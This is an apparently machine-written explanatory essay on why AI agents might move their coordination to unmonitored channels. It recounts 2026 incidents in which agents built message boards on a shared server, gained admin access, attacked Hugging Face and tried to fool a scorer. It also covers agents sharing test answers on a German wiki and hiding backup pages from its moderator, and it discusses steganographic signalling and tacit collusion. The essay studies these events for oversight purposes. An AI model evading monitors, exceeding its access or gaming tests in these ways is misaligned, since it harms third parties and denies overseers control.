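# Why coordination among AI agents might migrate to unmonitored channels

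## What does it mean for coordination to leave an audited channel?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then plans the next step.

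The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the person or firm that deploys agents and gives them tasks. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch the agents, such as the developer's or operator's staff, an auditor or a regulator.

Agents that work together need ways to affect one another, and overseers watch only some of them. This raises the question of when agents, or the people who run them, would move their coordination from a watched channel to an unwatched one. The question stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

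### Why operators run agents in groups

The main attraction of agent groups is speed. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a small company. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model with different instructions. They post findings in topic channels, message each other directly and work on the same files. Across 12 benchmarks, these groups matched the average score of a single agent that produced the same amount of text, in about a third of the estimated running time. Letting the single agent think for longer recovered about four fifths of the group's gain in quality, so the group's main advantage is that its agents can think in parallel. Groups can also be far larger than nine agents. Zarov and colleagues cite some 10,000 OpenAI agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof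 for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Agents working in parallel need to coordinate only when their tasks interact. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) gives the example of one agent watering a garden while another goes shopping, where neither has anything to tell the other. In the paper's experiments, each agent planned routes for some of the robots in a shared space, where one agent's robots could collide with another's. On a larger version of the task, a team of six agents searched about twice as fast as one agent in the median run.

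Agents must compress what they know into messages, though, and some of it gets lost. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls this a "coordination tax." A channel that carries more context with less overhead lowers the tax, whether or not an overseer reads it. This is one reason coordination might drift to an unmonitored channel even if no agent is trying to avoid oversight.

Agents coordinate on who does which part of a job, what they have found, and whether another agent's work is correct. They can also coordinate on prices. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of those they are meant to serve or compete with, regardless of where it happens. Agents can collude in a logged channel or harmlessly divide up a job with no record. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of the message-board episode,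 makes the similar point that communication between agents is not a problem in itself.

Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents, except through coding tools that send out helper agents. But agents working for different employees did encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases, which nobody had set up as channels between agents.

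### A record and a reader

A channel is any means by which one agent's output can influence another agent, such as a direct message or a folder that both agents can open.

In an audited channel, something records the traffic and an overseer reviews it. The companion report to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research priorities, recommends that developers of agents build logs that capture inputs, tool use and reasoning. It separately recommends that those who deploy agents protect the logs and run monitoring and alerts on them. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which the report also discusses, addresses recording by requiring high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging.

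A hypothetical firm has 40 AI purchasing agents, one for each of its plants. They must discuss orders on a logged message system, but they can also write to a shared document and see the bids the others submit to suppliers. Any order above $50,000 needs a manager's signature, and a compliance officer reads the message log, partly to catch agents that split a large order to stay below that limit.

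Suppose the agents send 8,000 messages a day, 200 each. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each message can read 960 in an eight-hour day, or 12 per cent. If she starts at the top of the log every morning, the messages she doesn't reach are unmonitored, even if the log is complete. If software instead selects 960 messages at random, she has about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of seeing at least one message from an exchange of ten. Partial review can therefore still help if nobody can predict which messages she will read, although a single message from the exchange may look innocent by itself.

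Human reviewers also tire. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face a stream of automated decisions come to trust the output and approve requests by reflex. They suggest slipping known bad items into the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. This makes the word "actually" in the definition testable. If a firm's officer catches none of the planted order-splits, the firm is keeping a log but not auditing it.

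Software can also do the reviewing, if someone turns it on. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the evaluations behind the 2026 incident. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into another company's systems.

### Four cases that look alike

People speak loosely of agents "going off the record", and the phrase covers at least four situations that call for different responses.

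**A forbidden channel.** One of the purchasing agents needs $120,000 worth of steel. It uses the shared document to ask two others to buy a third each, which keeps every order below the limit. The firm requires agents to discuss orders in the message system, so the document is an unsanctioned channel, one they had no permission to use for this. It may still be a monitored channel. If the compliance officer reads the document's edit history every evening, she will find the request that night. A ban at least gives her a rule to check the agents' behavior against, and the firm can back it with a technical block.

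**A permitted channel that nobody watches.** In this case, the firm allows its agents to post specifications and delivery dates in the same document. An agent that posts that plant 12 will take no steel before June breaks no rule, yet 39 other agents learn something useful about when to buy. The overseer has no violation to find, so she can only decide whether the document deserves a dedicated reader and what that reader would cost. Of the four cases, this one looks closest to the everyday contact that Reid and colleagues found in firms.

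**Agents can hide meaning inside a watched channel.** The agents stay on the message system and the officer reads every word. But one agent closes its messages with "regards" when it intends to bid and "thanks" when it intends to hold back, and the others have learned what each word means. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. According to Reid and colleagues, the signal can sit in word choice, in the choice of topic, or in the size and timing of bids. They cite an experiment in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, playing repeated two-player games, developed the kind of simple signalling that hidden collusion would need. This is evidence that agents can develop such signals, but not of how often deployed agents do. More logging would not help, because the log already contains every message. Having software reword each message before delivery blocks many such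 signals, but not all.

Agents can coordinate without sending messages. Suppose a firm's 40 purchasing agents can see each other's bids. Over some weeks, each one learns that when it bids higher, the others follow and everybody pays more, so all 40 settle at the same low figure. The firm may be delighted, since it never wanted its own plants bidding against each other. But if the agents belonged to 40 rival firms, the suppliers would be facing buyers who had stopped competing without agreeing to.

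Sellers can do the same in reverse, as each learns that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise. Reid and colleagues point to research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after stations adopted pricing software. The programs did not use language models and had no explicit means of communicating. A visible bid or price still counts as a channel in the sense used here, because it influences what other agents do. Reading messages will turn up nothing, so an overseer has to examine outcomes using what economists call a screen, a statistical test for signs of coordination in data such as prices.

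The last two cases are easy to mix up because both can involve a bid. An agent that bids $10,007, using the final 7 to tell the others that plant 7 wants the next contract, is sending a coded message. If it bids $10,000 and another agent matches it because matching has worked before, the bid contains no coded message.

### Who does the moving

Sometimes the agent itself moves the conversation out of the audited channel. Nobody told the purchasing agent to use the shared document; it was looking for a way to finish its task, and the document was available. Saying that the agent moved the conversation describes its behaviour and leaves open whether it had anything like a wish to escape notice. It might have written there only because the message system was slow.

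The operator can also cause coordination to leave an audited channel. The firm might put its agents on a platform that keeps no logs, or leave the document unread to avoid paying for a second compliance officer. In either case, the agents may be following their instructions exactly.

The third mover is a training process, in which case possibly nobody chose the move. Developers improve agents through reinforcement learning, which scores the results of many attempts and makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely next time. If purchasing agents that pass notes in the document close their orders faster, and speed earns a higher score, training will strengthen note-passing even though the score doesn't measure which channel agents use. OpenAI found a similar pattern when it reviewed its training records. In rare cases, agents had learned to use improvised channels while their official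 collaboration tool was switched off, and training then reinforced the habit. The company thinks the habit came from training with the official tool, where working with other agents is rewarded.

Zarov and colleagues offer more indirect evidence. As training went on, their agent companies still almost always refused harmful actions, but they reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. Reporting less to humans is different from switching channels, but it can also make overseers lose sight of a group without anyone having planned it.

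An operator, an agent or a training process can move coordination out of an audited channel, and it matters which one did because they respond to different things. An operator can weigh a fine against the money the move saves. An agent has no job or savings to lose, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter it. A training process changes only when the developer changes what it rewards. A single episode can involve all three, as when training instils a habit, an agent acts on it and an operator has left the monitor off.

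### Why finance is the comparison

Banks and traders have long had the same choice between monitored and unmonitored places to do business, and research on how they chose has its own vocabulary.

A **regulatory perimeter** separates the persons or activities that a rule covers from those it does not. *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023) traces the perimeter around American banking to the colonial era. Only firms inside it may carry on the business of banking, and in return they must accept supervision that firms outside it do not face.

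**Regulatory arbitrage** means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays the same. Di Lucido and colleagues describe the typical case as a firm outside the regulatory perimeter that offers a bank's services while avoiding most or all of a bank's obligations. The economist Charles Goodhart used the term "boundary problem" for the wider tendency of restrictive rules to push activity outside their scope.

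**Shadow banking** is bank-like lending and borrowing outside bank regulation. A company that makes long-term loans with money it must repay to investors next week takes the same kinds of risk as a bank, even if it doesn't call itself one.

**Leakage** is the share of a rule's intended effect that activity outside the perimeter undoes. If a rule cuts a risky type of bank lending by $100 million, and lenders outside the perimeter respond by making $30 million more of the same loans, leakage is 30 per cent.

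All of these except shadow banking have a ready counterpart in the purchasing firm. The perimeter is set by the firm's rule, which covers the message system. Agents that settle the same order-split in the shared document are engaging in arbitrage, and leakage is the share of the rule's intended effect that is lost as a result. To calculate that share, the firm would need data from both inside and outside the message system, but it keeps data only from inside. Researchers in finance often have both. Over several decades, they have compared lending, prices and trading before and after a rule changed, among the firms it covered and their uncovered rivals, to estimate how much activity stopped and how much only moved.

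## What happened when AI agents built their own channels in 2026?

Two episodes from 2026 left unusually full records of AI agents writing to each other in places nobody had set up for it. In the first, OpenAI's agents left messages on a server inside the company, and hundreds of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the second, OpenAI agents traded test answers on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Both groups were in training or taking tests, not working for customers.

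### From a first note to a second board

OpenAI runs such agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many sandboxes shared one server, called Artifactory, which agents used to install software packages. Agents could also leave files there, and Wijk and colleagues point out that the server does not hide one user's activity from another.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began with training tasks that agents could not finish. On 8 May, an agent needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. While looking for a way out, it left a stray file on Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a protein database file. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They were able to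 because the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also had write access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports an earlier account, given by OpenAI staff at a conference, that dates the origin to 7 May.

Two groups of OpenAI staff saw the board before anyone cleared it. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using it, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

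The first board ended after the agents' own traffic overloaded Artifactory and brought it down on 4 July. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, took it offline and switched to a fresh copy. The switch erased every message as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or realize how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI says the earlier sightings hadn't reached them because of weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Its remedies, which suggest where the gaps were, are clearer rules for when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run. But poor communication can't be the whole explanation, because the test continued even after the responders of 27 June had worked out what the agents were doing.

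Tests resumed on 7 July after the security work. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave text on the server and had a board again. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. Replacing the server deleted the old messages but not anything the model had learned about leaving them.

### Eleven days on the second board

ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. On the second board, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing there. About 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on that board by the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues.

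The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Agents on the board spent much of their effort trying to fool this scorer. When an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped their own work to help, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

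The agents feared a scorer that would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests involving Artifactory credentials, and the company linked its agents to the break-in a day later. At the time of the alert, the second board was 11 days old and the note about the protein file was 68 days old.

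Artifactory had stored the messages all along, so the board had a record without a reader.

### How much the outside investigation could establish

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed starts on 7 July. They did not examine the May notes, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. OpenAI could also redact the published text, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

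They received 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. They estimate that this covered a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the main board in the week they studied. Three people could not read that much in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

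These reading agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the outlook of whichever agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. Greenblatt has called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to *How good are slop-vestigators*. The message counts are fairly reliable because they come from the board's own entries, but the findings about what agents wanted depend much more on AI-written summaries.

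Critics also questioned the investigators' independence. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who argues that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

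### Why the agents started writing to each other

OpenAI's explanation starts with tasks that had no known solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The notes in May also began with blocked tasks.

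Some of that gap may reflect time. An agent stops once it solves its task, while one that is stuck keeps looking around and has longer to stumble on a board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. The figures don't separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of having more time.

The channels often began when an agent left a note or file on an outside system, either as external memory or to test what the system allowed. Another agent would find it, infer that another agent was present, and reply. In the purchasing firm, this would be like an agent keeping its own to-do list in the shared document until a second agent adds a line. A rule against messaging other agents would not cover the first step, because the first agent is not yet messaging anyone.

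Once a board existed, agents gained a lot by pooling their work. The agent that started the main July board was running short of its allowance when another agent arrived with the same task and far more allowance left. The first handed over its notes, and the second went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents near the end of their runs tried experiments that could ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

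OpenAI also suggests that the agents carried over habits from training with its official collaboration tool. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits the explanation, but testing it directly would require a second model given the same training without the tool.

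In hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents in separate runs used a public code repository to leave messages for later agents, according to Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*. Most of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which suggests that the cause is not specific to OpenAI.

All of this happened with reduced safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products. It later found that using the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Because that result concerns break-ins, it is only weak evidence of how often an agent working for a customer would leave a note for another agent.

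### The German wiki

DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made some 13,000 edits within a week, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

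Many of the agents were taking a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes the procedure. Each agent had to look up a number on a public statistics site, wait between ten and ninety minutes, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. An agent on the fourth question would write down the questions it had been asked and its answers, which let another agent still on the second question of the same task prepare. The typical agent was active for about two hours, but its pages stayed up for about two weeks before the moderator deleted them, so later agents could use them.

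The agents also resisted the cleanup. On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies under names the moderator would reach last.

Activity fell to zero on 22 June. According to Nolan, the researchers who uncovered the case reported that it stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI appeared on the site, and they inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. The timing fits that explanation, but it would look much the same if a test had ended. A last burst of edits on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July, so if staff did step in, they stopped one group of agents without ending the practice.

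Published counts of the activity vary widely. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, when Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) has 18,000 messages. The figures cover different things:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
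|---|---|---|
| 18,000 messages, 3,700 names | Agents' posts on DseWiki over six weeks | Ars Technica |
| Nearly 17,000 edits | Edits on the wiki attributed to agents | ICTbusiness |
| More than 15,000 edits | Edits on DseWiki attributed to agents | Seetharaman and Satter |
| 14,591 revisions | Everything in the public data from 1 May on, across four wikis | De Marzo and colleagues |
| 13,661 edits, 3,099 names | The same data without accounts flagged as human or left blank | De Marzo and colleagues |
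| 5,929 edits, 1,201 names | Only agents that wrote at least once on a page about a test task | De Marzo and colleagues |

The last three rows are successively filtered versions of one dataset. The higher figures probably include posts that never entered it, since ICTbusiness reports that the researchers released a redacted version. However, De Marzo and colleagues describe the data as the complete record. The name counts don't show how many agents there were, because an agent could change its name and several could share one. The 1,201 names are unrelated to the roughly 1,200 agents on the Artifactory board.

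The reported durations differ because they cover different periods of activity. The main activity lasted a month, from 24 May to 22 June. Including the July burst makes it nearly six weeks, and also counting from the agents' first test edits on 11 May brings it close to the two months that Nolan gives.

### How outsiders traced the agents to other sites

A group led by Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, made the discovery. After the Hugging Face attack, the group went looking for other agents on the open internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of sites agents might be able to write on, then checked its suggestions, which included old wikis.

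Once the group published its data, other people could search for more of the agents' writing. Within hours, a German researcher named Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his own AI agent look for the same odd usernames and reused phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Others looked for identical text that appeared on two sites at about the same time, or for the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some traces led to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other companies use it too, so an Azure address alone is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI.

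The agents' usernames worked well as fingerprints because they varied so little. De Marzo and colleagues split the 1,201 names into 4,128 pieces and found only 256 distinct pieces, the most common being "Open", "AI", "Agent" and "Research".

By 9 September, the searchers had found traces on more than ten further sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, drew on six sets of investigators. One counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports at least 12, and Axios reports at least 14. Many sites appear on more than one list, so the counts cannot be added together. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten, and most named the same core group of wikis, text-storage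 sites and university link shorteners.

Most of the finds were small. A chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher received close to 30 edits between May and July. Agents used simple text-sharing sites to exchange more than 100 messages about one Iowa cancer task. Axios says that much of this lacks independent confirmation and that volunteers had not tied most of the new sites to any company.

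The method finds only agents that write like the ones already found, on pages that anyone can read. It would miss a group that used different names or a private server like Artifactory. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had "no idea how much is out there".

### A warning, or a crowd of imitators?

Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself rather than for METR, sees the Hugging Face attack as a major warning. She was struck by how many agents took part, how ambitious their projects were, and how readily some gave up their own chances to help the group. She thinks the agents made little effort to hide from people, but could easily have made more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems increasingly often.

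De Marzo and colleagues offer a simpler account of the wiki. Each agent that arrived had to choose a page to write on, a name and a way of wording its message. The wiki's records show what was on view before each edit, so the researchers could compare it with what the agent then wrote. For all three choices, an agent's chance of picking an option was close to that option's share of what it could see. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new names did too.

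For wording, they fitted a formula to pairs of competing forms, A and B:

P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page, μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. Suppose 80 per cent of the uses on a page call the fourth question "R4" and the rest call it "#4". If μ_A is 0.05 and μ_B is 0.04, the next agent writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.78, close to the 0.8 that pure copying would give. For terms that agents invented on the wiki, the two μ values add up to 0.09 on average. For ingrained habits such as capital letters, they add up to 0.28, because the agent often writes what it would have written anyway.

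Each page of the wiki was consistent within itself but different from other pages. The agents' similar underlying models could explain a resemblance across the whole wiki, but not these differences between pages. In 348 cases, the wording on the page conflicted with the wording in recent use across the wiki, and the agent followed the page 72 per cent of the time. Nobody logged what the agents read, so this result concerns the wording they could see, which they may not have read.

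Copying explains how the coordination spread and what it looked like, but not why a first agent left a note or why agents wanted each other's answers. De Marzo and colleagues stress that this explanation isn't reassuring, because whoever writes first can steer many imitating agents without access to the model.

According to OpenAI, one agent in the Hugging Face attack stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part. A few refused, and one agent's objection stopped another from emailing a stranger for access to data.

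### Were they trying to escape their watchers?

Seetharaman and Satter report that agents on the German wiki discussed how to evade detection and mask their behaviour, and the backup pages were clearly meant to survive a human moderator. In the Hugging Face case, agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. In at least a fifth of the transcripts, the agent showed interest in altering its own record, though in the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the scorer. Only a handful of agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

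But reasoning about how to avoid human attention was rare and weak in the transcripts Wijk and colleagues searched. The places the agents chose were also poor hiding places. One was an OpenAI server, and the other was a public website where about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company. When agents changed how they communicated, the reason could be mundane. One agent set up a separate inbox on the Artifactory board because the main list had grown too long to handle.

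The first notes fit a simpler explanation, which is that the agents needed something and had no permitted way to ask for it. The 12 May agent needed a file, and the one that opened the main July board needed ideas for an impossible task. On the wiki, agents needed answers before a deadline. The researchers who found these agents think OpenAI had allowed them to read the web but not to post. The efforts to avoid detection and preserve pages seem more like attempts to protect an already useful channel than the reason for building it.

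The agents in these cases had no audited channel, so their coordination did not move away from one. The cases show that agents will build a channel when they have a use for one and nobody provides it, but not which channel they would choose if a monitored one were also available.

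## When does it pay to move activity outside a rule's reach?

Banks can often make the same loan through a lender that regulators supervise or through one that they don't, a choice that the agents of 2026 lacked. Economists have long studied what determines which one banks use. Their reasoning is mostly about costs, so it is easy to apply to a purchasing agent. It is less certain that agents respond to costs and penalties in the way the reasoning requires, and experiments from 2026 had mixed results.

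### Goodhart's boundary problem

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, set out the argument while the financial crisis was under way. A rule that requires banks to do what they would do anyway costs them nothing, so it gives them no reason to move activity outside its reach. But if a rule makes a bank turn down profitable loans, or fund more of its lending with its shareholders' money, the bank earns less.

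This cost falls only on firms inside the regulatory perimeter. Suppose a bank and a finance company both charge 6 per cent on a loan, and a new rule costs the bank one percentage point, leaving it with 5 per cent. The finance company can cut its rate to 5.5 per cent, win the customer and still keep more than the bank would have.

The argument also depends on customers and investors being able to switch. If borrowers see the two loans as much the same, business moves to the finance company. But if the bank offers something they can't get elsewhere, the rule can constrain the bank without driving much business away.

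The outflow is therefore a by-product of the rule's success, and better drafting won't remove it entirely. Goodhart accepts that the problem affects his own proposal, with the economist Avinash Persaud, to vary banks' capital requirements as conditions change. He expects critics to call any boundary unfair to the firms inside it and costly for borrowers, and he thinks they will be partly right.

Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022), in *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, point out that investors who left the protected sector for better returns may rush back in a panic, which leaves firms outside it short of funding. Being inside the perimeter is worth much more in a crisis than in calm times.

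Activity does not necessarily leave the regulated sector over time. Arseneau and colleagues estimate that supervised institutions' share of US financial assets rose from roughly 65 per cent in the early 1980s to about 75 per cent by 2020. But unsupervised institutions played a growing part in the credit boom before the 2008 crisis. The researchers do not claim to know what caused either change.

In *Border problems*, Goodhart and Lastra (2010) describe a second porous boundary, between countries with different laws. AI agents can cross both boundaries at once, as OpenAI's agents did when they wrote on the German wiki.

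### Kane's cycle

The economist Edward Kane described regulation as a cycle in which a rule leads to avoidance, which leads to a new rule. In the purchasing firm, agents get around the signature rule by splitting a large order into three. The firm then adds up all orders for the same material in the same week, so an agent spreads its order over three weeks, and the firm lengthens the window to a month.

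Each time the firm tightens the rule, avoidance gets slower, but the rule also covers more innocent orders, such as those of two plants that happen to need steel in the same month. Their agents now wait for signatures they didn't need before, which gives them a reason to look for a way around the rule too. The cycle stops if the next way around the rule is more trouble than obeying it, or if the firm decides that the remaining avoidance isn't worth preventing.

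The people in charge of replacing the server at OpenAI didn't know about the first message board, so they had made no rule against it for agents to avoid. The second board therefore wasn't quite a turn of this cycle, although it looks like one.

### A condition for moving

A simple inequality puts these pieces together. It is an illustration, not an established result, and the numbers are invented. Activity moves out of the official channel when

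C > M + pF + V

The purchasing agents have no money of their own, so it makes sense to count everything in minutes of delay to an order:

- C is the cost of complying. The firm holds each message until someone has reviewed it, which takes 10 minutes.
- M is the cost of moving. Writing in the shared document and getting another agent to look there takes 2 minutes.
- p is the chance that an overseer finds the exchange and acts on it, here 5 per cent.
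- F is the penalty. The firm cancels the order and the agent starts again, losing 100 minutes.
- V is the value of what the official channel alone provides. The firm makes its plants honour promises given in the message system. Promises in the document have no such protection, and broken ones cost an agent 4 minutes on average.

The agents would lose an expected 2 + (0.05 × 100) + 4, or 11 minutes, by moving and 10 by complying, so they stay. If a backlog then raises the review delay to 12 minutes, they move, even though the penalty and the chance of getting caught haven't changed.

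An agent doesn't have to do this calculation for the condition to apply. A training process that rewards fast orders will favour whichever channel is faster on average. But a penalty affects training only if it lowers the score. If the firm discovers the exchange a week after the score is final, F is zero in training.

If an agent weighs the risk, p is the agent's own estimate of it, which may be far from the truth. The agents on OpenAI's July board worked hard to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Conversely, an overseer who watches secretly may catch agents but won't deter them, because they don't know they are being watched.

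### Why stricter auditing can push either way

Suppose the firm hires a second compliance officer. If she checks every message in the message system more closely, the delay rises from 10 minutes to 12. Nobody reads the shared document any more often, so p stays at 5 per cent. The agents move to the shared document, and the firm sees less of their activity than it did before it hired her.

If she reads the document's edit history instead, the delay stays at 10 minutes and p might double to 10 per cent. Moving would then lose the agents 16 minutes, so they stay.

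Many audits both add delay and raise the chance of detection. With a penalty of 100 minutes, each extra percentage point of detection adds one minute to the expected loss from moving. A stricter audit that adds 2 minutes of delay and raises detection from 5 to 8 per cent gives the agents more reason to stay, because it adds 3 minutes to the expected loss from moving and only 2 to the time saved. If the same delay came with only one extra point of detection, the expected loss and the time saved would both be 12 minutes, so moving would bring no net gain or loss.

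Reading the official channel more closely can improve detection outside it. If two plants stop messaging each other but keep placing orders that fit together perfectly, an attentive officer may wonder how they are coordinating. Relying on this would be risky, though, because silence has many innocent explanations.

### What a better official channel can do

The agents in the earlier example face a 12-minute review delay if they stay and an 11-minute loss if they move, so they gain by moving. The firm could reverse this by raising the loss to 13 minutes, either by increasing the penalty from 100 minutes to 140 or by making the message system more useful, perhaps by showing each plant's confirmed stock, so that V rises from 4 to 6. It could also cut the review delay back to 10 minutes.

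With a 5 per cent chance of detection, making the official channel one minute faster does as much to keep agents on it as adding 20 minutes to the penalty. With a 1 per cent chance, it does as much as adding 100 minutes. A good official channel is therefore most valuable where overseers are worst at finding the alternatives. It also works on an agent that ignores penalties, as long as the agent is trying to finish its task.

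A better channel can keep ordinary coordination in view, but collusion still calls for detection and penalties. An agent that wants to know whether plant 12 needs steel will use whichever channel is quickest. But an agent that wants to split a $120,000 order to avoid a signature would be asking the compliance officer to approve what she is there to stop. It would have to give up its plan to comply, and no stock display would make up for that.

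### Why agents may not come back

Moving also takes less time once another agent has moved. The first agent to use the document has to get others to look there, but later agents find a page already full of useful notes. If M drops from 2 minutes to half a minute, moving takes 9.5 minutes in total. Agents that would have stayed despite a 10-minute delay now leave, although the firm has changed nothing.

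A temporary backlog can therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose the delay rises to 12 minutes for a month and agents fill the document with notes. The firm then clears the backlog and brings the delay back to 10 minutes, which was short enough to keep the agents before but is not short enough to bring them back. The firm would have to cut the delay to below 9.5 minutes, make staying outside less worthwhile in some other way, or close the document.

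V can change too. If most plants now make their deals in the document, fewer promises in the message system are worth protecting. But if a big supplier fails and every plant rushes to find steel, a promise that the firm will enforce becomes much more valuable. The agents may then return to the message system, much as investors return to banks in a panic, and bring their broken deals from elsewhere with them.

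### When a tighter rule makes things worse

Even if most agents stay, the few that leave can undo the benefit of a stricter rule. Suppose the firm's agents have 1,000 exchanges a day, and mistakes or collusion cost the firm an average of $1 per exchange in the audited channel and $3 in the unmonitored one. Stricter review brings the audited figure down to $0.80. If a share x of the exchanges moves as a result, the average loss becomes

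0.8(1 − x) + 3x

The average loss is below the original $1 only if x is less than about 9 per cent. At 10 per cent, it is $1.02, so the rule has made things slightly worse even though nine exchanges in ten still follow it.

Whether to loosen or tighten a rule depends on how many exchanges the change would move, not on how many already escape it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 exchanges were already in the document and would stay there under any rule. The firm loses $1,400 a day, $800 on the audited exchanges and $600 on the others. If stricter review moves no other exchanges there, the loss falls to $1,240.

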